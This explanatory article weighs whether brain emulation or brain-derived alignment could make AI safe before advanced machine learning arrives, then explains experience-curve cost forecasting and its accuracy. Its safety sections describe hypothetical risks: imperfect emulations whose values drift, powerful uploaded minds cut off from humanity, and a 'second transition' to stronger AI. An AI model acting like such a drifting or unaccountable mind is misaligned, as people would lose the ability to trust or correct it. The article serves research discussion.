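# Could neurotechnology routes to safe AI arrive before advanced machine learning?

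## What are the neurotechnology routes to safe AI, and why does it matter when they arrive?

Neurotechnology routes to safe AI are proposals to make advanced artificial intelligence safe by way of the brain. They fall into two families. Whole brain emulation would run a working copy of a human brain on a computer, so that the first very capable digital mind would be a person or something close to one. Brain-derived alignment stops short of a copy: it would use brain measurements, or mechanisms that neuroscientists find in brains, to train, design or inspect AI systems of the ordinary kind. ("Alignment" is the field's word for making an AI system's aims match what people want.)

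Both families are in a race with advanced machine learning, meaning AI that developers build by training and that matches human experts at most cognitive work. AI companies do not need to copy a brain to make progress, and they are not waiting for people who want to copy one. If advanced machine learning comes first, a safety method that depends on the brain may come too late to be useful.

### What the routes draw on

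*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the aims of brain emulation. The report divides the work into three capabilities: mapping the brain's wiring, recording its activity, and modelling the brain on a computer.

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses, or junctions, between them. Making one, which is called connectomics, destroys the brain. Researchers chemically preserve the tissue after death, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading.

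Neural recording measures the activity of neurons in a living brain. Electrodes record the precise timing of signals from hundreds or thousands of cells. Microscopes that follow fluorescent indicators can cover far more cells, but usually too slowly to catch every signal. Hospital methods such as functional MRI cover the whole brain without surgery but cannot pick out single neurons. Wiring alone doesn't show how strongly and how fast each neuron responds, so modellers building an emulation use recorded activity to set those values and to check whether the finished model behaves like the original.

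Modelling turns the data into a running program. A model neuron can be a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or a set of equations that describes the ion channels in the cell membrane. Modellers test the program against recordings they didn't use to build it, or connect it to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

Brain-derived alignment uses the same capabilities to a lesser extent, and sometimes hardly at all. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) list eight proposals, ranging from fine-tuning AI systems on brain data to using neuroscientists' methods to look inside them. Their list includes detailed biophysical simulation of whole brains, but they expect a full solution at that level to be many years away.

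### Emulation and simulation

Most of the safety argument rests on a distinction from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of detail.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. A language model trained on a person's diary picks up the writer's style and opinions and can produce convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so many different minds could have produced the same pages, and training on those pages can't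 determine which one did. This matters most for safety in unfamiliar situations, and existing as software with unusual power would be an extremely unfamiliar one.

How much detail a whole brain emulation needs is unsettled. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, participants at their workshop favoured the middle levels, from networks of spiking neurons to models that include the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. Sandberg and Bostrom's hope depends on what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level a simple summary can replace the finer detail without changing what the brain does. Without such a level, they write, whole brain emulation is infeasible. If one exists, engineers would need to know the parts and how they affect one another, but would need to understand little about why the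 whole brain thinks.

### The case for emulation first

AI safety was not among the reasons that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for taking emulation seriously in 2008. They listed research, economics, personal survival and philosophy, and AI came up as a technology that might overtake emulation. The safety case took shape around the same time among researchers who worried about machine superintelligence. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, gave a compact version. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind.) Reconstructed as a chain, the argument runs:

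1. An emulation of a person starts with human values, because it inherits them along with the rest of the brain.
2. Other people can predict and manage it, because they have long experience of people.
3. It is software, so its owners can copy it and speed it up, and a few trusted people could do an enormous amount of careful work.
4. If it arrives before other advanced AI, the emulations can use the time to make that AI safe.

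The obvious objection to the claim about values is that humans are not reliably safe. Salamon acknowledged this with a picture of marching soldiers. Mineault and colleagues, who want AI researchers to learn from the brain, concede that humans wage war, favour their own and are easy to manipulate, and they doubt that using an exemplary person such as Gandhi as the template would solve the problem. They would rather copy selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, which is in effect an argument for brain-derived alignment over emulation. Being emulated might also change a decent person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a recent forum post, describes an uploaded human as very powerful, cut off from humanity and able to alter their own mind. The post nonetheless counts a true emulation as worth the risk, given the alternative. That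 seems a fair way to weigh the objection, because the alternative is an AI whose values are not inherited from anyone, and human failings are at least familiar.

Fidelity is a harder problem. *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's 2015 reading-group summary of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that preserving someone's values might take a more faithful copy than producing a worker who can do a job. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom thought it likely that a cruder technique would come before the faithful one and yield "a distorted human-ish mind". According to the forum post, this could happen because researchers will find some features of neurons very hard to measure, especially the slow changes that underlie learning, and will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. The resulting emulation might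 pass for the person over thirty seconds and then drift, as non-human learning rules gradually reshape it. The diary problem would then reappear inside the emulation. Nobody has built such an emulation, so this argument is untested. Still, competence is much easier to test than character, and a project under time pressure would probably achieve competence first.

Existing psychology could help people handle an emulation. Salamon's 2011 abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, suggests using psychology to choose whom to emulate and to design institutions that maintain good incentives for the emulations. This works as long as the emulation is unmodified. Grace's summary notes that people have much less idea how a modified emulation would behave. It adds that designers can build an AI with the aim of understanding it, whereas evolution did not shape the brain to be understood.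 Salamon agrees that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

Salamon uses the atomic bomb as a model of a technology race and estimates the American lead at four years. If the leading project reached emulation first and ran its emulations at a thousand times human speed, a four-year lead would give them four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures. At a hundred times human speed, they would have four hundred years. Salamon notes that this assumes a large stock of suitable hardware, which seems doubtful for early emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that running even simplified models of mammalian brains in real time strains today's computers, mainly because they have too little memory and the links between processors are too slow.

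Emulations also raise an ethical problem, because the human likeness that would make them trustworthy is a strong reason to think they could be mistreated. Salamon imagines saving a copy of someone at a moment of peak productivity and restarting from it whenever the person's mood changes, or repeatedly testing the same mind in a tightly controlled role, but grants that moral objections might rule out such practices. Bradley and Saad (2025) examine this conflict between aligning digital minds and treating them ethically, and include emulations among their cases.

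### Would it be safer to push for it?

Even safe emulations would leave a later risk. *Superintelligence* (2014) warns of a "second transition", from emulations to a more powerful kind of AI. Emulations might handle that transition better than we would, since they would already be fast and numerous. But the world would have to face two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one. According to Grace, Bostrom thought that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its total effect is unclear.

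Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger depends on the order in which the research happens. They thought emulation would broadly be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its arrival more gradual. They also thought emulations were more likely to destabilise world politics if poor computer security let thieves easily steal processing time. Their reason for wanting emulation early partly conflicts with Salamon's, because Salamon's four thousand years require fast, plentiful hardware, which would make the arrival less gradual. A supporter of developing emulation first can therefore hope for some of each benefit, but not both in full.

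Another worry is that emulation research would speed up the AI it is meant to forestall. Partial knowledge of the brain could feed neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular one. Bostrom ranked this as the least safe kind of AI, as Eth (2017) recounts. The forum post's main objection is that a project that solves most of the problem and then stalls would give AI developers useful parts without producing a trustworthy mind. Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg were less worried at a 2019 workshop, recorded in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. They thought emulation research might not help AI much, since it depends less on understanding the brain's algorithms than on copying them. The disagreement is about whether a project could copy the brain without understanding it. It probably could not if machine learning has to fill the gaps,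 although a reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes an exception for mapping whole-brain connectomes, which the commenter considers good for safety.

Opinion among the early advocates was never settled. Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer entry to AGI. Two years later, another workshop reached a best guess that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. According to Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser's report, which readers quote in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, timelines were the tiebreaker, because a push on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledge many shortcomings in how opinions were gathered, and neither workshop was a representative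 sample. But the two results are compatible, because one can believe both that the world would be safer if emulation came first and that trying to bring this about would fail or backfire.

### Why the date decides the value

Salamon called the question of whether anyone could make emulation come first "the part that I'm most uncertain about". The rest of the argument depends on the answer, because a thousandfold speed-up only multiplies whatever lead the emulations have. After the first successful run, the lead must also leave enough time for someone to check that the copy is faithful and doesn't slowly drift, and then for the copy to do the work.

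Efforts to speed up emulation are therefore most valuable when emulation and advanced AI are expected at about the same time. Grace's summary lists this among the conditions that favour promoting emulation. A few years' acceleration would make no difference if emulation were certain to arrive decades after AI, and would be unnecessary if it were certain to arrive first. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a meeting of about sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders in Berkeley. The organisers said they held it because expectations for AGI had moved earlier and they wanted to know whether neurotechnology could speed up enough to arrive first. Emulation that came later could still matter if governments halted AI development and waited for it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, concludes that most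 of the value of early investment comes from this scenario, and that the scenario is unlikely.

Brain-derived alignment has a looser deadline, because a method that makes one generation of AI systems somewhat safer is useful whatever happens later. But the method has to fit how developers build AI at the time, and it has to be ready before they train or release the systems that most need it.

### Three different arrivals

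"Brain emulation" covers three events that need separate dates, because they support different parts of the safety case. Forecasts often give a single date instead.

One is the first generic emulation of a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom require such a model to show the full range of behaviour typical of the species, including the capacity to learn. It need not reproduce a particular person and could draw on data from many brains. It would be a scientific landmark, and researchers might learn a good deal from it about how human values form. But it would not be a trusted colleague, because it would have no past conduct to judge it by.

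Brain emulation would arrive sooner under a looser definition. Sandberg and Bostrom include a lower level, the "functional" emulation, which only has to produce basic brain activity such as a waking state or slow-wave sleep. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as the set of properties a model must have to count as an emulation at all, and they stress that meeting this standard does not make a model accurate. According to the forum post, the standard does not appear to require modelling how the brain changes with experience. A system announced as the first human brain emulation could therefore be unable to form memories.

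The argument about trusted work depends on a different event, the first emulation of a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom ask that such an emulation resemble the original brain more than any other and retain most of the person's memories and skills. Their next level is the ability to fill the person's social role so well that acquaintances could not tell the difference. The level above that is whether the emulation is the same person, a question they set aside as philosophical. For safety work, the social role matters more than this question, because a project needs to know whether the copy will keep the judgement and loyalties for which someone chose the original.

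The remaining event, the first useful result from brain data, could come long before the other two, but its date depends almost entirely on what counts as useful. Mineault and colleagues say neuroscience has already helped by providing methods for interpreting AI systems and ideas for making them harder to fool. If that counts, the event has already happened. A stricter standard would require brain data to make a leading AI system measurably safer than cheaper methods could. Forecasts about brain-derived alignment mean little unless the forecaster specifies which standard applies.

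## How does an experience curve turn past costs into a forecast?

Nobody has sold a human brain emulation, so it has no price history to extrapolate. But laboratories have paid for years for some of what an emulation would need, such as brain maps and neural recordings. If the cost of a brain map has been falling steadily, a forecaster can try to estimate when a map of a whole human brain would become affordable. The methods for doing this come from the study of more ordinary products, such as aeroplanes, chemicals and solar panels, and are easiest to follow with those examples.

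Cost forecasts rely mostly on two regularities. One relates a product's cost to how much of it people have made, and the other relates cost to time. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, still rank them as the two best statistical methods known for forecasting average global costs from past data.

### Cost against experience and cost against time

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built. Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, extends this to other products. It is simplest in logarithms, where equal percentage changes become equal steps:

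change in log cost = w × change in log cumulative production

Cumulative production is the total number of units ever made, and w is a constant for each product, negative if the product is getting cheaper. Each doubling of cumulative production adds log 2 to its logarithm, whatever the starting point, and so adds w × log 2 to log cost. This multiplies cost by 2 to the power w.

If w is −0.32, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2 to the power −0.32, or about 0.80, which is a 20% cut. If a unit costs $100 when the manufacturer has made 1,000 of them, it will cost $80 at 2,000, $64 at 4,000 and $51 at 8,000. After ten doublings, at about a million units, it will cost around $11. Early studies suggested that a 20% fall per doubling was usual, but Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, think those early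 examples were almost surely a biased sample.

This calculation doesn't show when costs will fall. Each doubling requires making as many new units as have been made so far, so at constant output, unit costs fall more and more slowly. At 1,000 units a year, the factory in the example would take one year to cut its unit cost from $100 to $80, two more to reach $64 and another four to reach $51.

The other regularity is a generalised form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general version is an exponential time trend, in which log cost changes by the same amount, the drift μ, every year:

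change in log cost per year = μ

The equation has no term for production. With natural logarithms, a drift of −0.10 lowers cost by about 9.5% each year, which halves it about every seven years.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that the two laws forecast different things. The time trend gives the cost in a given year, while Wright's law gives the cost at a given level of cumulative production. Forecasting the cost in a given year with Wright's law therefore requires a forecast of production first.

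### Why the two laws usually agree

In practice the two laws have been hard to tell apart, for a reason that D. Sahal explained in a 1979 article, *A Theory of Progress Functions*. Suppose log cumulative production rises by the same amount r every year. Wright's law then changes log cost by w × r every year. But w and r are both constants, so this is just a time trend, with

μ = w × r

Nagy and colleagues checked this on 62 technologies by measuring w, μ and r separately, and found that w clustered tightly around μ/r. Lafond and colleagues repeated the test on 51 technologies with a different statistical model. Four of their cases show how the relationship works and where it weakens.

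| Technology | w | Fall in cost per doubling | r | w × r | Measured μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.849 | 44% | 0.582 | −0.494 | −0.498 |
| Solar modules | −0.380 | 23% | 0.318 | −0.121 | −0.121 |
| Wind turbines | −0.071 | 5% | 0.357 | −0.025 | −0.038 |
| Neoprene rubber | −1.447 | 63% | 0.015 | −0.022 | −0.021 |

The match is very close for transistors, solar modules and neoprene. It is poor for wind turbines, whose cumulative production grew erratically, violating the assumption of a steady r. The table also shows that a technology with a steep experience curve can still progress slowly. Neoprene became 63% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, but each doubling took about 46 years. Wind turbines became only 5% cheaper per doubling, yet their cost fell faster over time because a doubling took about two years.

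Cumulative production often grows steadily, partly because it is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues' approximation implies that if production grows at about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies only about a fifth as much as the growth rate of production itself. When cumulative production grows this smoothly, it tracks time so closely that past data can't show which of the two was driving cost.

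The time trend and Wright's law give different forecasts once growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if its cost follows the time trend. But at current growth rates, they note, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth in deployment has to slow before then. Under plausible scenarios for the slowdown, Wright's law gives $12 to $15 instead. They consider it an open question which law does better in these conditions.

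Whether experience itself lowers costs also matters to anyone who hopes to speed up a technology. If it does, a funder can make costs fall sooner by ordering more units. If costs simply fall with time, extra orders won't speed up the decline. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal link is not. Causation could run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The Second World War provides some evidence, because governments bought weapons for reasons that had little to do with price. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, a study of that period indicates that stimulating demand does lower prices, but that Wright's law and a plain exponential trend had about the same predictive power.

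### Shocks that accumulate

Costs fluctuate, so a forecaster has to decide how to interpret a jump. The traditional approach is to fit a straight line to the history of log cost and treat each departure from it as temporary. If this year's cost is well above the line, the forecast for next year returns to the line. Nagy and colleagues used this approach, following how earlier authors had presented the laws. Their forecast for solar electricity, made with data up to 2009, begins with a sharp one-year fall because costs had recently risen above the trend.

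Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest cost instead. They treat log cost as a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + μ + a random shock

A shock in this model never wears off. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so after ten years the cost reflects ten years of drift plus the sum of ten shocks. This describes many real changes reasonably well. A manufacturer who discovers a cheaper process will keep using it, and later improvements will build on it. Other shocks, such as a brief shortage of a raw material, surely fade, and the model wrongly treats them as permanent.

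Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk mainly because it forecasts better on average than the straight line, especially over short periods. They also like its simplicity. Most cost histories cover only fifteen or twenty years, which is too short for statistical tests to show reliably whether shocks persist. But the model is simple enough to calculate how large its forecast errors should be, and then check the result against many technologies at once.

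### How wrong should the forecast be?

To forecast the log cost over a horizon of τ years, the forecaster starts from the latest log cost and adds the estimated drift once for each year. The estimated drift is the average of the past m yearly changes in log cost. Because the intermediate log costs cancel, this average equals the difference between the latest log cost and the log cost m years earlier, divided by m. An unusual price at either end of that period can therefore distort the whole forecast.

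The result is a forecast of the median cost, with even odds of ending up above or below it. How far above or below depends on the volatility K, the standard deviation of the yearly changes. If the shocks are independent of one another, the variance of the error in log cost is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the bracket comes from future shocks. Each year adds one shock with variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years contribute K² × τ, no matter how much past data is available.

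The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the true drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m noisy changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. The same error in the drift is applied every year, so its effect on the forecast grows in proportion to τ, and the variance in proportion to τ². A longer record shrinks this term. The two sources of error are equally large when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, uncertainty about the drift is the larger source.

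Forecasters must estimate K from the same short record, which adds uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond account for this with a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal bell curve. The correction doubles the expected squared error when the record has only five yearly changes, and adds about 7% when it has 33.

Technologies that improve quickly also tend to be more volatile. Across Farmer and Lafond's data, volatility, K, rises by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement in log cost. They know of no prior reason to expect this, and suggest either that there is a trade-off between risk and return or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. DNA sequencing is the extreme case. Its drift is −0.84, a 57% fall in cost each year, and its volatility is 0.83. Based on 12 yearly changes, the formula gives a standard deviation ten years ahead equal to a factor of about 35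 in either direction. The median forecast is a fall of more than four-thousandfold, so it is fairly clear that the cost will fall, but the exact figure is too uncertain to plan a purchase around.

### Good and bad years that run together

The formula assumes that a bad year says nothing about the next one. In the data, bad years tend to follow bad years, and good years good ones, a pattern that statisticians call positive autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond model it by letting part of each year's disturbance carry over. The shock in a given year is a new disturbance plus θ times the disturbance of the year before. Shocks that run in the same direction cancel less, so the errors grow faster. The variance becomes K² × H, where

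H = [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

When θ is zero, H is τ + τ²/m, as before. For long horizons and long records, Lafond and colleagues give a much simpler approximation, in which autocorrelation multiplies the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). Farmer and Lafond set θ at 0.63, which makes this factor 1.9 and widens the range of likely outcomes in log cost by about 38%.

The value θ = 0.63 is better understood as a calibration than as a measured property of technologies. When Farmer and Lafond estimated autocorrelation directly from each technology's history, the weighted average was only 0.25. They got 0.63 by hindcasting, which means applying a forecasting method to past data and comparing its forecasts with what followed. They picked the θ that made the predicted errors as large as the actual ones, so it probably absorbs other faults in the model as well as autocorrelation.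 They also use one value for every technology because the individual records are too short to support separate estimates, though they would be surprised if the true value did not vary. Using 0.63 still seems right for someone who mainly wants realistic error bars, since an error range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide.

### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied this method to solar modules, which are the panels without installation. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes, and forecast as far as 2030, 17 years ahead.

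Over 17 years the drift lowers log cost by 1.7, which multiplies the price by about 0.18. The median forecast for 2030 is therefore about 15 cents per watt, in 2013 dollars.

The forecast's spread depends on τ + τ²/m, which is 17 + 289/33, or about 25.8. Roughly two thirds of this comes from future shocks and one third from uncertainty about the drift. Autocorrelation of 0.63 raises the total to an H of about 47.4. Multiplying H by K², which is 0.0225, gives a variance of about 1.07 and a standard deviation of about 1.03. One standard deviation is a factor of 2.8 in price, so the 2030 price has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 5 and 42 cents. The 95% range is about 2 cents to $1.13.

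That range includes the 2013 price. For modules to be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, log cost would have to end up at least 1.7 above the median forecast, which is about 1.65 standard deviations. About 5% of a normal distribution lies that far above its median, which gives Farmer and Lafond's headline figure of a 5% chance that prices would not fall over those 17 years. The same calculation without autocorrelation gives about 1.3%, so the disputable choice of θ changes the answer nearly fourfold.

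The forecast takes only θ from other technologies' data, which otherwise serve to test whether error ranges calculated this way are reliable. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that renewable energy costs have so far typically stayed within the 95% intervals.

### When does one technology undercut another?

Two such forecasts together give the chance that one technology will be cheaper than another in a chosen year. Farmer and Lafond set solar modules against an imaginary competitor. If both log costs follow the model independently, with records of the same length, then the difference between them is also normally distributed. Its mean, d, is today's gap (the competitor's log cost minus solar's) plus τ times the difference between the competitor's drift and solar's. Its variance, s², is H times the sum of the two squared volatilities. The probability that solar is cheaper τ years ahead is

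½ × [1 + erf(d / (s√2))]

Here erf is the error function, which converts a distance from the mean of a bell curve into a probability. When d is zero, the median costs are equal and the probability is one half.

The imaginary competitor costs a third as much as solar did in 2013, and its cost has no trend. The gap in log cost is about 1.1, and solar narrows it by 0.10 a year, so the median costs cross after about 11 years, in 2024. If the competitor's cost never changes, the formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years and a 72% chance after 17. If the competitor's cost is as volatile as solar's, the chances become about 18% and 66%. The added volatility doesn't change the date when the medians cross, but it makes the outcome less certain both before and after that date.

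### From a cost to a date

This formula compares costs, so it can't give the odds that brain emulation will arrive before advanced machine learning. Solar panels and coal plants produce electricity for the same buyers, who can choose whichever is cheaper. Emulation and machine learning are not substitutes in that sense, and the safety case for emulation depends on which one exists first. An emulation could cost far more than a trained AI system and still come first if someone were willing to pay for it.

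A cost forecast becomes a date only after someone has fixed a budget and a required product. Suppose a project needs a quantity Q of something whose unit cost today is c, and its backers will spend B. It becomes affordable when the unit cost has fallen to B/Q. On the time trend, the median wait in years is

log(c × Q / B) / |μ|

where |μ| is the yearly fall in log cost. Take a purely hypothetical project that would cost $10 billion today, with backers who will spend $1 billion, and a drift of −0.10. The median wait is 23 years. If the backers double their budget, the wait falls to 16 years. If the engineers then discover that they need twice as much of the product, it goes back up to 23. At this drift every factor of two, on either side, is worth about seven years, and a disagreement about how much data an emulation needs could easily run to several factors of two. Faster improvement makes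 these assumptions matter less. With a drift of −0.50, like that of transistors, a factor of two is worth less than a year and a half.

Uncertainty in the cost also makes the date uncertain. With solar's volatility and length of record, the chance that the unit cost is at most a tenth of today's is about 9% after 12 years, 50% after 23 and 81% after 40. Farmer and Lafond credit McCrory, whose work appears in a 1967 survey of technological forecasting, with an early calculation of this kind, which gave the probability of reaching a target level of progress by a given date.

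These percentages are the chances that the cost is below the target in a given year. The chance that it has been below the target at least once by that year is somewhat higher, because costs can dip below a target and rise again. A funded project could buy during such a dip.

To compare two technologies, a forecaster needs a distribution of arrival dates for each, based on a threshold in that technology's own units. The forecaster then calculates the probability that one arrives before the other. Farmer and Lafond's assumption of independence would be hard to defend here, because advances such as cheaper computing would help both emulation and machine learning.

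Keeping the product fixed is hard because the unit has to mean the same thing throughout the record. Farmer and Lafond regard electricity as a favourable case, since a kilowatt-hour has not changed, and television sets as an unfavourable one, since today's sets are much better than those of decades ago. Brain maps could easily have the same problem as television sets if an early cost figure covers a finished map and a later one covers only the images.

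The unit also has to include everything someone must pay for. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the price of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, while the other investment costs of a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. They therefore expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap the turbines become. A forecaster who extrapolated the turbine price alone would miss that floor. Forecasters could make the same mistake with brain maps, because software and microscopes may get cheaper much faster than human proofreading.

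## How accurate have experience-curve forecasts been?

Several groups have tested these methods by hindcasting, which means forecasting past costs from even earlier ones. The results are encouraging for ordinary industrial products. But they are a weaker guide to laboratory technologies that improve quickly, and brain mapping might turn out to be one of these.

### Tests on past data

Nagy and colleagues tested six laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The laws were Wright's law, the time trend, Goddard's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and the economist William Nordhaus's combination of Wright's law and the time trend. In Goddard's law, cost depends on annual production, so progress comes from economies of scale.

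Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, though the time trend was nearly as accurate. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, and beer and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Errors were also larger for forecasts further ahead. For household solar electricity, the expected error was about a factor of two 11 years ahead and a factor of five 21 years ahead.

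Nordhaus's combined law fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final comparison. This is typical of overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters fits the noise in a short record. Simple models have also done well in other tests. In *Beyond S-curves* (2022), Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues found that S-curves, which assume that progress starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, mostly did no better than a simple time-series model. However, a neural network gave lower errors for emerging technologies. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested forecasts of whether the best performance in a field would advance in a given year, using 2,393 predictions per model from 2005 to 2023. Adding twenty indicators about products on the market to four about the field's own history made the forecasts worse in most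 years.

Farmer and Lafond asked instead whether a forecaster can know in advance how large the errors will be. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of cost data. A real forecaster would use more data, but using short periods allowed many more tests.

The errors grew with distance much as Farmer and Lafond's formula predicts when it includes autocorrelation (the tendency of good and bad years to run together). Without it, the predicted squared errors were about half the size of the real ones. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the autocorrelation to match these same errors, so the agreement on overall size is weak evidence for the formula. Better evidence is that a single value worked at nearly every distance from one to 20 years, and that the errors had roughly the predicted spread. Forecasts also improved as the windows grew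 longer, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that the underlying trends were fairly stable.

Farmer and Lafond found no statistically clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond 11 years they did find one, with progress slightly slower than forecast, but they had data on far fewer technologies.

Lafond and colleagues then ran a similar test on 51 technologies, comparing Wright's law with the time trend. Their Wright's law forecasts used the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, mainly in the forecasts that looked furthest ahead, and there were few of those. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. A 2008 study by Alberth had found experience curves far more accurate than a time trend, but the two larger comparisons do not support that.

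### Models against experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from these models and from experts, as of various past years, with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to it. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. As an older example of expert error, Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, which were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

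In Meng and colleagues' test, every method underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, the opposite of Farmer and Lafond's long-range result. A forecaster therefore has no good reason to shift every trend in one direction. Meng and colleagues' result may also reflect a single good period for clean energy. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the research centre CMCC, the team cautions that the study covers one period and that the technologies are correlated.

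Energy planners now rely on such forecasts for large decisions. Way and colleagues (2022) used probabilistic cost forecasts, which they had checked against past data, to compare three futures for the global energy system. They concluded that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping fossil fuels. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that the large economic models used in climate policy have substantially overestimated renewable costs, while forecasts based on past trends did quite well. They compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from those models and found that 85% of the solar scenarios had costs above the median of their forecast. Much of the gap came from outdated starting costs, and once they corrected these, the medians mostly agreed.

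### The 2013 solar forecast, ten years on

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules started from $0.82 per watt in 2013, and its median for 2023 was about 30 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the typical module cost in 2023 at 26 cents in 2020 dollars, or about 23 cents in the forecast's 2013 dollars. Modules were therefore about a quarter cheaper than the median forecast.

This is a good result, but the test was not demanding. The forecast gave roughly two-in-three odds of a price between 15 and 63 cents, and its 95% range of about 7 cents to $1.26 included even an unchanged price of 82 cents. The median is more informative, because it was off by a factor of 1.3, while a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of 3.5.

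Nagy and colleagues' forecast of the price of solar electricity seems to have been less accurate. They expected household systems to produce it for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer's average across countries for 2022 is 9.7 cents. That average is not limited to household systems, which Nagy and colleagues expected to cost about 50% more than industrial ones. The comparison is rough, because the average gives small, expensive markets the same weight as large ones. The price of electricity also depends on installation, sunshine and interest rates, so an accurate forecast of panel prices does not guarantee an accurate forecast of electricity prices.

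### Which technologies did the tests cover?

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their improvement was not statistically significant. The 13 include crude oil, maize, gas-fired power and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. Dropping them was reasonable for a study of how improving technologies behave. But Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to choose which to keep, and someone making a forecast partway through would not have had that record.

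The hindcasts therefore show how large the errors tend to be for technologies that went on improving, but not how often a technology improves for a few years and then stalls. Anyone forecasting the cost of brain mapping faces both uncertainties. The original 66 can't show how often technologies stall either, because the data came from whatever past studies were available. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warn of a strong sample bias, since people tend to publish experience curves for products that got cheaper.

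Slow, steady industries also dominate the sample. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, a category that includes metals. Milk, with 79 years of American data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, while DNA sequencing accounts for 28, none of them more than seven years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight doesn't change the overall picture.

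Only five of the 53 technologies got cheaper by 30% a year or more: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. All five were also more volatile than any of the other 48. Only nine technologies have records long enough to test forecasts 20 years ahead, and transistors and memory chips are the only fast improvers among them. So the evidence that anyone can forecast a fast-improving technology two decades ahead comes from the chip industry. That industry had huge markets and unusually regular progress, and neurotechnology so far has neither.

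### DNA sequencing

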